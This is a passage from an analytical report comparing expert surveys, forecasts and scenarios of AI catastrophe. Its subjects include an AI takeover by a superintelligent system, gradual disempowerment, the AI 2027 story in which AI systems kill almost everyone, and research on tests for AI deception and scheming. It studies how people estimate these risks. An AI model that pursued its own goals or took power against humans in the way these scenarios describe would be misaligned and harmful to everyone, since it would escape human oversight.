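Counts of laws and papers need a standard for comparison. Nobody can observe the probability of an AI takeover, so researchers usually ask specialists. In surveys since 2020, they have asked how likely, how severe or how worrying various AI scenarios are, and these questions can produce quite different rankings.

### Five well-known scenarios

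The first direct comparison of scenarios was an online survey run in August 2020 and published the following year. Its organisers wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be responsible. One was Bostrom's story of a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of world domination. Two were the parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. A final option covered everything else.

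The median answers for the five named scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%. The group therefore thought Part I of Christiano's account, in which people slowly lose influence to systems that pursue measurable goals, was about as likely as a takeover by one superintelligent system. The organisers remarked that the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. They gave no count to support this, but if it is true, attention was skewed relative to the probabilities the group assigned. They also noted that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, which left less time to scrutinise them.

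"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. If respondents underrated this last option, as people did in the fault-tree experiments, 20% was too low. The list may also have favoured sudden catastrophes, because only one of its five named scenarios was clearly gradual, and people tend to judge a danger more likely when it is listed under several headings.

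Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate of how likely the superintelligence scenario was since their first year in the field. The story's fame evidently had not stopped them from revising their estimates. But the organisers pointed out that these researchers might still find the story plausible and merely expect some other catastrophe to come first.

We should interpret the similar medians cautiously. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and the median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who don't know which scenario is most likely will also tend to spread their probabilities evenly.

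### A panel on 24 risks

Six years later, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger comparison. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they included university researchers, staff of government AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, but each rated only the risks they claimed to know about.

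For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. In terms of deaths, level 3 ("substantial") meant 1 to 99, level 4 ("severe") meant up to a million, and level 5 ("catastrophic") meant more than a million. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's text reports them.

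| Risk | No new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

"AI pursuing its own goals" is the closest of these to a takeover, and power centralisation is the closest to a gradual scenario. The panel gave them almost the same probability, but neither match is exact. Power centralisation means that the owners of AI gain power over everyone else, whereas in gradual disempowerment the owners may eventually lose out too. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from criminals, a misaligned system or an accident, so it isn't really a scenario. An AI system that helped someone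 make a bioweapon could count under both of the first two headings, so adding up the rows would count some catastrophes twice.

The experts estimated that safeguards would cut the probability for competitive dynamics by more than half, but for power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means. Perhaps ordinary policy would slow a race between companies more easily than spread their profits. But the survey described the safeguards in a single sentence, and Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

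### What counts as a catastrophe

These probabilities look alarming for a five-year period, partly because a risk could reach level 5 in any of ten ways. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in losses, the collapse of democracy around the world or a global loss of privacy. One expert may therefore have been thinking about the cost of cybercrime while another was thinking about a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues concede that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

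The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows how much risk estimates can depend on how an event is defined. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its own panel of AI experts about events by 2050. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Because the question was about events, it left little room for gradual scenarios such as a slow loss of human influence.

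Averaging also raises the Delphi figures. If eight out of ten experts answer 5% and the other two answer 85%, the mean is 21%, about four times what most of the group answered. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

They also ranked the risks by mean severity on the five-point scale. The top five scores lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. The score also doesn't measure expected harm. A risk certain to kill a few dozen people scores 3. A risk with an even chance of doing almost nothing or killing over a million people also scores 3, although its expected death toll is thousands of times higher.

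The choice of experts may also have inflated the estimates. Some had nominated themselves, and all rated risks in their own areas, which they may have chosen because they were worried. This makes comparisons between risks less reliable, since 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and only 34 in environmental harm. In a separate question, everyone saw the full list and picked up to three top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%) and power centralisation second (24%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it was 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience might explain such differences.

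The survey's most important weakness for this report's question, listed among its own limitations, is that experts may find it easier to picture how a security failure would reach the catastrophic threshold than how a gradual social change would. The five-year limit adds to the problem, because a decline that takes 30 years will have done little of its damage by 2030. Both should push gradual risks down the ranking, yet power centralisation still came near the top.

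### Worries with and without a list

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was highest for false information such as deepfakes (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%). It was 73% for dangerous groups having tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian control, and 71% for worsening inequality.

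In the survey's ranking by concern, a sudden scenario, in which a powerful system with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, came seventh. Two scenarios that are more gradual ranked lower. Automation that leaves most people economically powerless came ninth, and powerful AI systems that reduce humans' role in decisions came tenth. This order fits the idea that sudden scenarios seem more frightening, but the three are close together near the bottom. Grace and colleagues note that respondents may call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and their data can't separate these reasons. Respondents also thought that taking actions to attain power was the least likely of 11 traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043.

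The survey is better known for its questions about extinction, which had median answers of 5% or 10%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that these questions did not specify how extinction would happen. The answers therefore can't be used to compare scenarios, since someone who answered 5% could have been thinking of either a takeover or a slow decline.

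A different approach is to ask people what worries them without giving them a list. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, and sorted 3,718 answers by theme. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, while 7.1% named jobs and 3.9% named the concentration of power.

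O'Donovan and colleagues take the 3% as evidence that speculative risks get too much attention. The figure suggests that extinction is not what first comes to most AI researchers' minds, but it is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% could still name deepfakes as their main worry, because they expect to see the effects of deepfakes every day. A separate theme, the alignment and control of AI systems, accounted for another 4%, and some of those answers may have been about takeover.

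Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In *FAQ*, Grace replies to critics that her survey had a response rate of 15%, compared with 4% for O'Donovan's. (O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey.) She adds that her invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same median probability of extinction as the whole group, 5%.

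### What experts would pay for

Funders need to know what work would help, which these surveys did not cover. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 experts rated the areas they knew. They rated each of these from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and again on whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's score for promise was the product of its two average ratings.

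The experts ranked three areas of multi-agent research 7th, 8th and 11th, though the count of conference papers found that multi-agent safety was the main topic of fewer than 1% of safety papers. They ranked tests for deception and scheming third, and these also belong to a group of topics with very few papers. The experts thus favoured both a dramatic danger (deception) and an undramatic one (multi-agent problems) over much of what researchers publish, which fits the idea that measurability and commercial incentives shape research more than good stories do.

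The ranking is based on very few answers, with only six or seven people behind each multi-agent score. If one of the seven who rated the importance of multi-agent evaluations had answered 2 instead of 5, that area would have dropped from 7th to 15th or lower. O'Brien and colleagues excluded another 29 areas because too few people had rated them. They also left governance and social research off the list from the start, so the survey can't show whether experts would rather fund work on gradual disempowerment.

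### Severity beside coverage

The Delphi panel used the same 24 categories as the count of laws and policies described earlier, so we can compare the two. The table lists every risk whose probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% even with pragmatic safeguards, along with its rank in the enlarged archive of more than 1,000 documents.

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe with safeguards | Coverage in laws and policies |
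|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | Middle |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Middle |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Among the five lowest |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Middle |
| Power centralisation | 11% | Among the five lowest |

None of these risks is among the five that the documents cover most, which include loss of privacy and security vulnerabilities. The panel gave each of those five a probability between 5% and 10%. Policymakers therefore don't seem to follow the experts' ranking. Two of the risks that the documents cover least are slow and structural.

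That does not prove that policymakers are neglecting them. Most of the documents come from US government bodies, while the experts considered harm worldwide. General competition and environmental laws may already address part of the problem without appearing in an archive of AI documents. Privacy rules may deserve many pages because they prevent much harm that falls short of catastrophe.

The comparison could also miss a skew that experts and policymakers share. Suppose a takeover and a gradual loss of influence are equally likely and equally bad, but both groups have read the same gripping stories and think a takeover is twice as likely. Policymakers then give takeover twice as much space, which matches the experts' estimates, so the comparison shows no skew.

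If experts do overrate sudden dangers, the gap for power centralisation is more telling, because they rated it highly despite that bias. But power centralisation may be salient too, because it involves recognisable people, the owners of a few very rich companies, whom experts read about in the news. Gradual disempowerment has no such recognisable figures. It also has no category of its own among the 24, so neither the panel's probability estimates nor the policy count covered it separately.

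## Forecasting studies and detailed scenarios of the future

Bostrom warned in 2002 that good stories may distort people's estimates of risk. Since then, a psychologist has studied how working through scenarios affects experts' forecasts, and a team of AI forecasters has published an unusually detailed story and graded its predictions as their dates passed.

### Good stories and burdensome details

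Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people should suspect themselves of "overestimating the probability of those scenarios that make for a good story". He calls this good-story bias and suggests giving more credence to boring hypotheses and less to dramatic ones. He reasons from how fiction works and gives no data on whether people have the bias.

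His example of a boring scenario is humanity suddenly going extinct, with no other civilisation taking its place. He notes that hardly anyone makes films about that, while heroes who fight off robot warriors are fun to watch. So the bias he describes favours struggles that people might win. It would count against both gradual disempowerment and a takeover that is over before anybody notices it.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, opens with a line from the comic opera *The Mikado* about "merely corroborative detail", which props up "an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative". His subject is the conjunction fallacy, the error behind the Linda problem. Alignment Forum's *Burdensome details*, a wiki entry on the same idea, explains that every detail in a theory needs its own evidence, whereas the details a theory leaves open "can be summed over". If a takeover could happen by several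 paths that exclude one another, then

*P*(takeover) = *P*(path 1) + *P*(path 2) + … + *P*(path *n*).

A novelist has to choose one path. A forecaster doesn't, and gives up most of the sum if she does.

In another essay that year, Yudkowsky complained about people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as if the films were historical cases. Screenwriters choose events to please an audience, so a film is no evidence about what AI will do. Arguing that AI won't be like *The Matrix* only partly avoids the problem, because the discussion is still about a question taken from the film.

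### What scenarios did to experts' forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts from experts, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes made better forecasts, but this advantage disappeared among the experts he put through a scenario exercise of the kind that consultants sell to companies to reduce overconfidence.

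One exercise was about whether Canada would break up, and another was about the Japanese economy. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts first answered a simple question about Canada, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave probabilities for many detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

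Econlib (2006) quotes Tetlock's explanation that the images are vivid, the plotlines are plausible, and it becomes "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory predicts sums like these, since the exercise unpacks a general possibility into named cases. It's more surprising that the foxes who specialised in the subject did worst, while the hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd hypotheticals protected them. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was stronger for stories about change than for stories in which things stay the same. An AI researcher who prides herself on taking strange possibilities seriously is much like the foxes who specialised in the subject.

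Probabilities that add up to 2.09 are obviously wrong, so consultants usually end by asking people to scale their numbers back to a total of one. That may not restore their original estimates. Suppose a fox begins with a 30% chance that Canada breaks up and a 70% chance that it doesn't. After the exercise, the probabilities she gives to stories of break-up add up to 1.2, and those for stories of survival add up to 0.9. Scaling them back gives break-up 1.2/2.1, or 57%, nearly twice her original answer. According to Collins, Tetlock's foxes did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

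LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and it also calls for caution because an exercise that makes people expect change will look inaccurate whenever no change comes. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. A slightly different vote might have made the confused foxes look prescient, though their probabilities would still have added up to an impossible total.

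Scenarios don't have to cause this confusion. In a later forecasting tournament, some participants received less than an hour of training a year in developing scenarios, including checking that their probabilities added up to 100%. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the tournament's training a rare case where teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

### Months of argument about extinction

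If imagining a catastrophe makes it seem more likely, forecasters who spend months reading about AI catastrophes should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a test of this. Between June and October 2022, 169 people estimated the risks from various threats to humanity, first alone and then in teams. They were rewarded for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-run questions, and 80 experts. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

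The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%. They looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds, and again neither side moved much. But the two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave AI a 30% chance of causing at least one of these, and the worried group gave it 40%. So they disagreed partly about how soon and how lethal the harm would be, and not only about whether AI is dangerous. A survey that asks only about extinction this century would not show this.

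These forecasters were harder to sway than Tetlock's. Perhaps people resist scenarios from an opponent but not those they build themselves. In any case, the teams mostly exchanged arguments, so the tournament didn't test the effect of a good story.

AI has since progressed faster than both groups predicted. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July of that year. Across the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about the long run. Forecasters who are hard to excite can evidently make large errors too, by failing to imagine how fast things could change.

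### How *AI 2027* came about

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to correct that failure with a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. In the story, a company called OpenBrain automates its own programming, then its own research, and builds a superintelligence during 2027. The story has a "race" ending, in which the AI systems kill almost everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which the company changes course in time.

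The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then threw away the whole draft and wrote it again. They drew on trends in the data, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played crises) and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it in a more engaging style. On the website, the team wrote that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours", and so were unusually frank about where the forecast's vividness came from.

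Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy. They admit that a concrete scenario depicts only one of many possible futures, but they think describing a whole future helps them notice connections and questions they had missed. A concrete scenario also lets anyone check years later who was right. They invited people to argue with the scenario and planned to give prizes for the best alternatives.

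The team chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and suggested treating the story as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of progress at least that fast. Many readers remembered the year but not the qualification. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to prevent misunderstandings, and in January 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a post to correct common ones.

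Writing a story forwards, one step at a time, may also make events happen too fast. Suppose five things must happen in turn, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking two years. A writer who always picks the most likely next step will reach the end after 30 months. But the probability that all five steps are quick is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The median total is 66 months, because in the middle case two of the steps are slow. Although each choice is sensible, the story takes less than half as long as the writer should expect. This effect would bias scenarios towards sudden change even if writers had no preference for dramatic stories.

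### Grading the story

So far the AI 2027 scenario has been more accurate than its sceptics expected, though how much more depends on who assesses it and how. An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. The scenario was only five months old at the end of August, so a month's delay means that events were moving at about five-sixths of the predicted speed.

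In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made a more formal estimate of how fast reality had moved compared with the story, using each numerical prediction. AI systems were supposed to improve from 72% to 85% on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, exceeding the predicted $18 billion. Overall, reality was moving at roughly 65% of the story's pace.

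They then used that figure to adjust the dates. The start and end of 2027 were 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing each by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, that period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% figure is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the predictions are averaged. It is the average across categories of prediction. The average of the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete grew at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published. However, that graph contained an error, and actual progress was at 104% of the pace their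 model should have shown.

A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as test scores and data centres, which are poor guides to what AI can do in the world. The speed-up that AI gives to software research, which drives the whole plot, was only 17% of what was predicted. The scenario's team explain that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the story, which is a fair explanation of the gap but also an admission that their original estimate was too high. One of them replied to the critic that AI companies' revenue had by then exceeded the scenario's prediction.

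By August 2026 the gap had narrowed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. Their biggest error was expecting the public to treat AI as a much more important issue by then. The survey they had chosen as a measure showed no rise. In the story, China also merges its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened.

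In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% in the most aggressive version of their mathematical model.

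The table shows how the team's dates have moved. The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The forecasts since August also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Most likely year 2027; Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of programming | Kokotajlo's median 2029; Lifland's in the early 2030s |
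| April 2026 | Full automation of programming | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | Probably 2027, according to the whole team |

The forecast dates moved later in November, mainly because of METR's estimate, and then earlier in April. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change to faster progress in AI programming than they had expected. If the forecasters had only been defending their story, they would probably have kept the date at 2027.

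The predictions in *AI 2027* that have come due concern programming, revenue, computing power and politics. They come from the part of the story that both endings share, so they don't test the part that frightens people. Even if all of them had been correct, they would not show whether the race ending is likelier than the slowdown ending. They are also compatible with gradual disempowerment, since companies automating everything they can is just what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The number of things *AI 2027* got right therefore doesn't show that a takeover is on schedule.

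### What a detailed story is good for

The experiments on unpacking suggest that stories inflate probabilities, but people who never spell out a future also make mistakes. Someone can believe in "a slow loss of human influence" for years without deciding who loses what first, or why the losers don't vote to stop it. They discover these gaps when they have to write the chapter about 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues' habit of discarding a complete draft makes sense because writers have to reach the ending before they learn which early chapters can't lead to it.

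A story with numbers in it can also fail in public. Kokotajlo had written a scenario in August 2021 that foresaw "chain-of-thought" reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps, as well as sweeping American controls on the export of AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. It made mistakes too: Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* team as acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. Anybody can make this list because the scenario was specific. (One successful scenario is still weak evidence for the method. People reread it because it came true, and nobody has collected the scenarios that didn't.)

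Gradual risks could also be described in a detailed scenario like *AI 2027*. Critch, Christiano and Kasirzadeh have written stories about these risks, but without dated figures that readers could check against events. A writer could start from the 60% of output that goes to pay and forecast that share for 2028, 2030 and 2035, then do the same for the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and the number of government decisions that no official reviews. The writer would have to say which of these changes first and how voters respond.

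Forecasts of slow changes can be scored, though the results take longer to arrive. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise may likewise help in predicting some parts of a gradual AI scenario but not others, and it would be useful to know which.

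### A test or a piece of evidence

Whether a story should change anyone's credence depends on how easily someone could have written it if its conclusion were false. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply her odds by

*P*(someone writes a convincing story, if the claim is true) / *P*(someone writes a convincing story, if the claim is false).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives a 10% chance to some AI catastrophe. A good novelist with no constraints can make nearly anything convincing, and might write a convincing story 99% of the time if the catastrophe will happen and 98% of the time if it won't. Such a story should raise her credence only to 10.1%. Now suppose the writers must respect real budgets and chip supplies, and must answer every objection from a panel of sceptics. They might succeed 90% of the time if the catastrophe will happen and 60% if it won't. A success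 should then raise her credence to about 14%, and a failure should lower it to under 3%. The failure should change her credence more, but she will seldom hear of one because writers seldom publish the stories they couldn't finish.

Alexander's livelier prose makes no difference to either probability, so it shouldn't change what she believes. A story is useful as a test when its writer has a model of how the world behaves, uses the story to find out what the model implies, and says beforehand what would count against the model. Critch did something like this when he changed which jobs disappear first in his production web and checked whether the ending stayed the same, although he judged the result himself. The AI Futures Project's mathematical model had a harder test in November 2026, when it gave a low probability to what METR found, and the project's members then looked for what was wrong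 with it.

Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020) describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Tetlock to connect stories with forecasts. Analysts turn each scenario into a "question cluster", a group of testable hypotheses for forecasters to work on. Forecasters who see only the questions need not be influenced by the story.

Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate when they work from a single scenario. Grading one scenario by its pace has a similar weakness, because forecasters can read nearly every surprise as a sign that the scenario is running early or late. "Right, but at the wrong time" is also one of the excuses Tetlock's experts gave for failed forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo do tell readers to check first whether events are heading in a different direction, and they reported China as a miss, not a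 delay. But they quantify only speed, not direction. With an equally detailed gradual scenario alongside *AI 2027*, forecasters could check which of the two better predicted each new figure.

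## Models of how attention to a risk spreads

Many people who have heard of *AI 2027* have never read it. They know about it from a friend, a headline or a stranger's post, and what they say about it affects what other people think. Most of the experiments described so far showed each person one message, so they don't measure how people influence each other. Economists and risk researchers have modeled how concern about a danger spreads through a population, and psychologists have tested parts of these models.

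### Copying the crowd

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can end up copying one another's mistakes. In an informational cascade, a person sees what others did and has good reason to do the same, whatever her own information suggests.

Suppose people decide one after another whether a waste dump is dangerous. Each has private evidence, such as a talk with a doctor, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier decisions, but not the evidence behind them. Both answers are equally likely at first, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

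The first person follows her own evidence. If the second person's evidence agrees with her decision, he decides the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

| First two decisions | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 |
| Both wrong | 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.21 |

If the first two people agree, the third copies them even when her own evidence points the other way. Two right decisions are about 3.05 times as likely as two wrong ones, while her evidence favours the opposite answer by only 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, so she still sees a 57% chance that they are right. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her decision. He copies too, and so does everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their decisions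 cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

The probability that the crowd is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. One person alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching everyone else helps only a little. If 11 people had shown one another their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong 8% of the time.

In this model, three out of four cascades reach the right answer, so agreement is some evidence that a belief is right. But agreement among ten thousand people is no stronger evidence than agreement between two. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes the same point about a viral resignation post from an AI company.

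Cascades like this are also easy to stop. If somebody publishes one new piece of evidence against the crowd, no better than what each person already has, the odds in the crowd's favour drop from 3.05 to about 1.3. The next person whose own evidence disagrees with the crowd will then follow that evidence instead. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 years of such models and lists this fragility among their main results, along with inaccurate decisions.

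### Adding social pressure

Real alarms are often harder to stop. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein suggest one reason is that people also care what others think of them. They describe an availability cascade as a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, which leads more people to repeat it.

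Suppose two neighbours say that the local dump causes cancer. A third doubts it but agrees out loud because he doesn't want to seem stupid or callous. A fourth hears three worried neighbours and decides that they can't all be wrong, though she would have stayed calm if the third had been honest. The third neighbour is an example of the reputational side of the cascade, which at first changes only what people say. The fourth is an example of the informational side, because her belief has changed.

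Availability strengthens both, because each repetition makes the harm easier to bring to mind. Meanwhile, people hear fewer doubts. A resident who thinks the newspapers are overreacting finds fewer neighbours who will say so, and begins to wonder what she has missed. If she speaks up, people expect her to justify herself at length, but they don't expect this of worried residents. Kuran and Sunstein think that doubts people are afraid to voice in one period may not occur to anyone in the next.

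A cascade can happen only if people have little first-hand knowledge of the danger and differ in how readily they respond to others. Widespread alarm alone doesn't prove that one has happened. If millions of people separately decide that flying is dangerous after a plane crash, they are all relying on availability without copying one another.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who start cascades on purpose "availability entrepreneurs". They pick out striking incidents, pass them to journalists and compare each new danger to a famous old one. Both campaigners and companies do this. Companies have, for instance, publicised enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. Many availability entrepreneurs believe what they say, and even a misleading campaign can do good. Suicide hotlines have encouraged the belief that suicides surge around Christmas, when donors are most generous.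 The rate isn't unusually high then, but Kuran and Sunstein think the donations may save more lives than are lost because of the publicity.

Campaigners can't start a cascade about just any risk. Kuran and Sunstein think Americans are far more likely to become alarmed about nuclear power than about sugar, because they can see at once how inconvenient it would be to give up sugar. Campaigners may face the same obstacle with gradual disempowerment, since preventing it could mean giving up cheap and useful AI services.

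### Love Canal and Alar

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. A school and houses later stood on and around the site. After the canal overflowed in 1976, the local press reported that residents feared for their health. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door, led the homeowners' association and planned to take a child's coffin to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. New York State declared a health emergency in 1978 and agreed to move 239 families. In 1980, after newspapers reported on a leaked study that found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, President Carter ordered another 700 families moved. That year Congress passed the Superfund law, which set aside $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites.

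According to Kuran and Sunstein, other scientists discredited the most frightening studies, and by 1999 nobody had proved that the site posed a significant risk to anyone. In 1980 the state's governor appointed a panel of experts, which endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this made no visible difference. In the simple model of copying, such a report should have stopped the cascade. Social pressure might explain why it didn't, since people who questioned the danger risked being accused of helping a cover-up. Residents may also have distrusted experts the governor had picked.

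Their second example is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* told an audience of about 40 million that Alar caused cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. Schools stopped serving apples, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The Environmental Protection Agency first put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure.

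Negin had already disputed this kind of account in 1996, in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*. He writes that studies completed after the broadcast, including one by Alar's manufacturer, confirmed earlier evidence that Alar causes cancer in animals. The EPA decided in late 1989 to ban Alar because long-term exposure posed unacceptable risks. NRDC's *All About Alar*, which is not a neutral source, adds that the baby-food company Gerber had stopped accepting Alar-treated apples by 1986, well before the broadcast.

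Both sides could be partly right, because a chemical can cause cancer and still be much less dangerous than campaigners estimate. Negin agrees that the public overreacted, and thinks viewers mistook a long-term, cumulative threat for an immediate one. If so, that mistake partly explains why the threat got attention.

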